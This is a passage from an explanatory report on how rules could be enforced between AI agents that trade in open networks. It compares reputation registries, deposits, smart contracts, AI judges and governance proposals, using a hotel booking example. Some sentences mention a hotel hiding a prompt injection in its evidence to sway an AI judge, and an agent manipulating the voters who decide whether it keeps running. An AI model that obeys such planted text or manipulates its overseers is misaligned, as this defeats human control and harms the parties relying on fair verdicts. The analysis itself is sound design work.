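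Johnson calls the US practices the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test AI models, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises them for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. But the practices are voluntary and are addressed mainly to the organisations whose agents cause the incidents. If an outside agent entered a hotel's systems, the hotel could report it only if the agent's operator had set up such a channel, and the practices would not oblige the operator to reply.

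## Can rules be enforced when no one is in charge?

Incentives can replace a central supervisor when a purchase is small and software can check its terms. They work much less well when someone has to decide what happened outside the computer system, or when an offender can easily return under a new name. Most proposed schemes also need somebody to admit members, appoint judges or vouch for newcomers, so they still rely on some of the authority they were meant to replace.

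### Reputation without a gatekeeper

A reputation system publishes customers' ratings so that later customers can avoid bad sellers. A marketplace can limit reviews to its own buyers and delete fake ones, but an open network has nobody to do this.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a reputation system for such networks. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain). An identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a description, which can point to its A2A agent card. A reputation registry stores ratings, and a validation registry records independent checks, such as another party rerunning the job. The checks are meant to match the stakes, which can range from a pizza order to a medical diagnosis. The standard leaves payments and penalties to other software.

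The system went live in January 2026. By October, blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). Most of them probably do nothing. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied every registration and review on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to 13 May. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of the agents on the three chains had a valid description that listed at least one service. Nobody had yet launched the validation registry on any of the three chains, so customers could rely only on reviews.

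At least 98.7% of reviews on each chain included no evidence of a payment or a task. One published version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification requires agents to authorise reviewers beforehand and limits scores to between 0 and 100. The software that Xiong and colleagues examined did neither. It only stopped owners from rating their own agents, and an owner can get around that by opening a new wallet. Requiring authorisation would have made spam harder, but it would also have let sellers choose who could review them.

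Xiong and colleagues calculate how many top ratings a cheat needs. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the maximum is 100, the number needed to reach a target t is:

k = n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t), rounded up

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten perfect scores to reach 90. On Base, where the median review cost $0.0027 to post, those ten scores would cost less than three cents. The median agent needed only one perfect score to reach 90. Because the software accepted almost any number as a score, a single rating of about −155,000 could have cut the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9 to zero.

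To look for fake reviewers, the researchers traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probably coordinated. Some of these reviewers may be genuine, since one company can fund wallets for many real customers. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of rated agents on Base would have had no reviews.

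Cheats had little to gain on Base, where the median agent had received 70 cents in payments. Hotel bookings would give them a much stronger motive. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, requiring proof of payment and limiting the influence of reviewers with the same funder. But a dishonest hotel can still produce proof of payment by paying itself through a second wallet, losing only the fees. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to extend the standard, gives full weight to a score only after 1,024 reviews. At Base's prices, those reviews would cost a cheat about $2.80 unless the system also screened the reviewers.

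Zhang and colleagues instead limit how much a stranger can take. In their system, each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links can cover it. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer reports back. A good report frees it and a bad one uses it up. Suppose honest agents have extended two links, worth 10 euros each, to a fraudster with thousands of fake hotels. The fake hotels can vouch for each other endlessly, but every payment from an honest agent must cross one of the two links, so honest buyers can have at most 20 euros at risk.

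A prototype kept losses within the limit in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities. Approving a common payment cost roughly 4 to 21 cents. However, the network starts from a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and these agents act as gatekeepers because a new seller pays one of them for its first link. A 900-euro hotel booking would also need 900 euros of spare trust between buyer and hotel, which a new hotel would struggle to obtain.

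### How large must a deposit be?

A deposit gives even a new agent something to lose. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents put money in escrow, where neither side can withdraw it, before they accept high-stakes tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence, the money goes to the injured party or an insurance pool.

The necessary size depends on what the agent's owner could gain by cheating. Suppose a hotel can gain g from a hidden fee. Let D be its deposit, and q the chance that someone detects the misconduct and a judge upholds the claim. If the hotel keeps the fee either way, its average profit from cheating is:

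g − q × D

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less, so a deposit deters the hotel only if:

q × D ≥ g, or equivalently D ≥ g ÷ q

If the fee is 50 euros and q is 0.2, the deposit must be at least 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250 euros. At exactly 250 the hotel would break even by cheating, so a cautious designer would ask for more. If the judge also made the hotel return the fee, the minimum deposit would fall to 200 euros.

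The size of the deposit depends heavily on how often the judge upholds customers' claims. If customers notice 80% of hidden fees but the judge upholds only a quarter of their claims, q is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If signed records led the judge to uphold half the claims, q would rise to 0.4 and the deposit would halve to 125 euros.

Judges also make mistakes against honest hotels. If an honest hotel loses its deposit with probability p, what deters cheating is the difference between the two risks:

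(q − p) × D ≥ g

If p is 2%, the deposit rises to about 278 euros, and an honest hotel loses about 5.60 euros per booking on average. Customers may then be tempted to invent claims, especially if someone who lost 50 euros receives the whole deposit. It would be safer to pay customers their actual loss and put the rest in the insurance pool.

A single deposit is also too small if the hotel cheats many guests at once. With ten guests, the hotel gains 500 euros. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so a 250-euro deposit costs the hotel only 223 euros on average. Deterring this would take a deposit of about 560 euros.

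The hotel could also withdraw its deposit before anyone complains. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer describes a registry that makes members wait before they can withdraw their deposits. For hotels the wait would be long, because guests often book months ahead. A hotel with 1,000 advance bookings and a separate deposit for each would have 250,000 euros tied up, which a chain can afford more easily than a family business.

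Nobody cheated in the original hotel booking, but a deposit could still have encouraged the search company to check its summaries. Suppose a check costs 10 cents per booking and catches every lost condition, and that 1% of unchecked bookings lose a condition. With q still at 0.2, a deposit of 0.10 ÷ (0.01 × 0.2) = 50 euros would make checking worthwhile. That is affordable, but it would cover only a small part of a traveller's 900-euro loss.

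### What a smart contract can check

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it under conditions fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues tested one in a prototype market where one agent buys an image from another:

1. The buyer's agent pays into the contract.
2. The seller's agent makes the image and signs a record of the work.
3. The seller sends the image's digital fingerprint but withholds the image itself.
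4. If the record meets the agreed conditions, the contract pays the seller and the buyer gets the image.

Neither side has to trust the other to go first. But the signed record is only the seller's account, and it doesn't show that the image is any good. Special hardware can provide stronger evidence of which program ran, if the buyer trusts the manufacturer. Mathematical proofs of the computation don't require that trust, but producing one currently takes far longer than running the computation. Xu and colleagues accept that disputes need deadlines, rules of evidence and an arbitrator. They have no solution for sellers who misreport how much service they provided.

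In the hotel case, a smart contract could have enforced the price limit and checked a field marked "refundable", much as a signed authorisation would. But it could not detect whether a guest arrived to find the room occupied. Someone has to report such facts to the contract, a role programmers call an oracle. Either party could abuse this role, since the hotel could report that it provided a room when it hadn't, and a guest could use the room and then falsely claim a refund.

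Tomašev and colleagues suggest using an AI judge as the oracle. Because attackers could manipulate these judges, they want independent bodies to supply them and test them strictly. A hotel, for instance, could hide a prompt injection in its evidence. If the parties disagree about which bodies are independent, they need an authority to choose the judge.

### Verdicts that anyone can recompute

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a way to check a judge or gatekeeper without appointing another above it. In Kroehl's system, MolTrust, software compares each action an agent proposes with its signed authorisation and signs a verdict. Anyone with the same data can repeat the comparison and should get the same answer.

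If the authorisation had set a 600-euro limit, the verdict on the 900-euro charge would have been "deny". The traveller could have shown the verdict to the hotel, the bank or a court, and none of them would have had to take MolTrust's word for it. But the verdict would not have stopped the charge, because the parties to a transaction decide for themselves whether to act on it.

Kroehl also wants groups of rival organisations to be able to check that they are applying their shared admission rules. The proposed Combined Evidence Protocol gives a positive result only if all of these conditions hold:

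- 31 days have passed since the group fixed its thresholds, with no valid objection.
- At least 101 qualified participants rely on the rules.
- These participants form at least four independent clusters.
- No participant has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33% of it.

The software puts participants in the same cluster if largely the same parties endorse them. This makes it harder for one company to present its own accounts as independent organisations.

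The conditions measure how widely and evenly a group has adopted its rules. They are much less informative about whether the group was right to exclude a particular hotel. Recomputing a verdict also does not correct false data, so if a hotel lies about its cancellation terms, everyone will get the same wrong answer.

Kroehl, who runs MolTrust, reports that it has operated since March 2026 and had only dozens of agents in its registry by June. The five-part check works only on a test network with lower thresholds, and nobody has tested how well the clustering withstands a determined attack.

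### Designs for whole markets

Some researchers want to build the rules into the market where agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets with barriers that limit how far a crash inside them can spread outside. In one example, two AI assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for a special currency, which it can spend on something that matters more to its user. AI monitors would watch the trading, automated adjudicators could freeze suspicious transactions, and people would decide the hardest cases. To keep out fake identities, the market could require proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan.

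*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes circuit breakers, a verified legal owner for every agent, and small fees on interactions between agents. Such a fee could discourage an assistant from reserving every refundable hotel room in a town. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that safety checks cost money, so agents that run them may lose business to agents that don't, unless customers will pay more for certified agents.

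Someone would have to run this market, keep the register of owners and set the fees, so these plans describe a well-designed central institution more than enforcement without one. Both papers contain only proposals, and *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for pilot projects, such as managing a university campus's energy grid.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) objects to letting one agent plan a job, carry it out and judge the result. It proposes dividing these powers, as a constitution divides them between parliament, government and courts. For the hotel booking, a contract would set the price limit and refund terms, the search agent would look for a room, and an independent verifier would check the result before any money moved. This check would have caught the lost conditions if the contract had recorded them correctly.

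Appeals would go to a "Judicial DAO". A DAO is an organisation that makes decisions through rules and votes on a blockchain. Kroehl cites research showing that voting power in DAOs often ends up with a few participants, so the court might be less independent than its name suggests. Ruan belongs to the foundation behind the platform, and the main case study, an international financial settlement, is hypothetical.

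*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people affected by an agent decide whether it may keep running. In each period, supporters and opponents would contribute units of a special governance currency. The system would add up the square roots of each side's contributions and square the total, which favours broad support over wealth. For example, five supporters who give 4 units each produce a score of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 units produces a score of only 36, despite giving more than the five supporters combined. If support exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent would receive a limited computing budget, enforced by its hardware.

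The formula works only if every contributor is a different person. If the opponent split the 36 units among nine fake identities, those units would count for (9 × 2)² = 324, enough to shut the agent down. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system prevents this. They consider the main unsolved problem to be that the agent could manipulate voters, and they exclude agents that could cause irreversible harm from the scheme. The scheme might suit a pricing agent used by all the hotels in a city, but it would not settle one traveller's complaint.

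| Mechanism | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Identity and reputation registries in public use; no validation registry on the three chains studied by May 2026 |
| Trust limits (Zhang and colleagues) | Prototype tested against simulated attacks |
| Escrow (Xu and colleagues) | Prototype tested on image generation |
| Recomputable verdicts (Kroehl) | Small live system; group-wide check on a test network only |
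| Agent markets (Tomašev and colleagues) | Design only |
| Separated powers (Ruan) | Design with a case study on paper |
| Collective authorisation (Chandra and colleagues) | Mathematical model with proofs |

The live registries show that strangers will use an open system and that its ratings are easy to fake. The prototypes show that some of the technical parts work. None of this evidence shows that forfeitable deposits or AI judges reduce misconduct between real companies.

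### Platforms, states and open networks

Under federated governance, a platform can do several of these jobs more simply. It knows its members, can hold their money until a customer is satisfied, and can expel a dishonest hotel without proving its case to a worldwide network. A hotel that depends on the platform for bookings may fear expulsion more than the loss of a 250-euro deposit.

A platform can also misuse the same power. It may write the rules, judge the disputes and compete with the companies it judges. It may also treat a large hotel chain leniently because the chain brings in a lot of commission. Kroehl's recomputable verdicts could be more useful here than in an open network, since members could check whether the platform had followed its own published rules. If it had not, they would still need a regulator or another platform to move to.

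States can enforce rules on people who never agreed to them. A court can order a company to hand over its logs and pay damages, and a regulator can fine a platform. Reid and colleagues look for gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, and those gaps are the strongest candidates for public enforcement. But courts are slow, and few people would go to court over a 70-cent data lookup. Claimants must also identify a legal person to sue, and court orders are hard to enforce abroad.

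Open networks are most attractive for small payments. A buyer of cheap data can keep each payment tiny and stop after one bad result, whereas a traveller making one large booking has no such protection. Zhang and colleagues report that x402 processed more than 160 million agent payments in the year before June 2026. An open network also gives a business somewhere to trade if a platform excludes it unfairly or if the courts where it operates are unreliable.

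### What the hotel customer could recover

Suppose the traveller has no use for the non-refundable room and wants the 900 euros back.

| Arrangement | What the traveller could recover | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Open network with reviews only | Nothing | The traveller can only leave a bad review |
| Open network with a 250-euro deposit | At most 250 euros | The search company posted the deposit and a judge finds it negligent |
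| Open network with a smart contract | All 900 euros | The contract contains the traveller's own conditions and still holds the money |
| Open network with recomputable verdicts | Nothing directly | The verdict could support a claim elsewhere |
| Platform | Up to 900 euros | The platform's rules promise a refund when an agent exceeds its instructions |
| State | Up to 900 euros | The traveller has a legal right to cancel or wins a claim against one of the companies |

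The smart contract gives the fastest result, but it would fail if the search agent set it up after losing the traveller's conditions. The contract would then require only a double room, and it would pay out the 900 euros once the hotel had supplied one. To prevent this, the assistant would have to create the contract itself before passing the job on.

A platform could correct that mistake, because its staff can compare the traveller's original request with the booking. It could refund the traveller immediately and recover the money from the search company's later earnings. If the platform refused, the traveller could use the legal rights described earlier, such as California's 24-hour cancellation rule. In an open network, the traveller has the same rights but may be unable to enforce them, because the search company may be known only by a wallet address.
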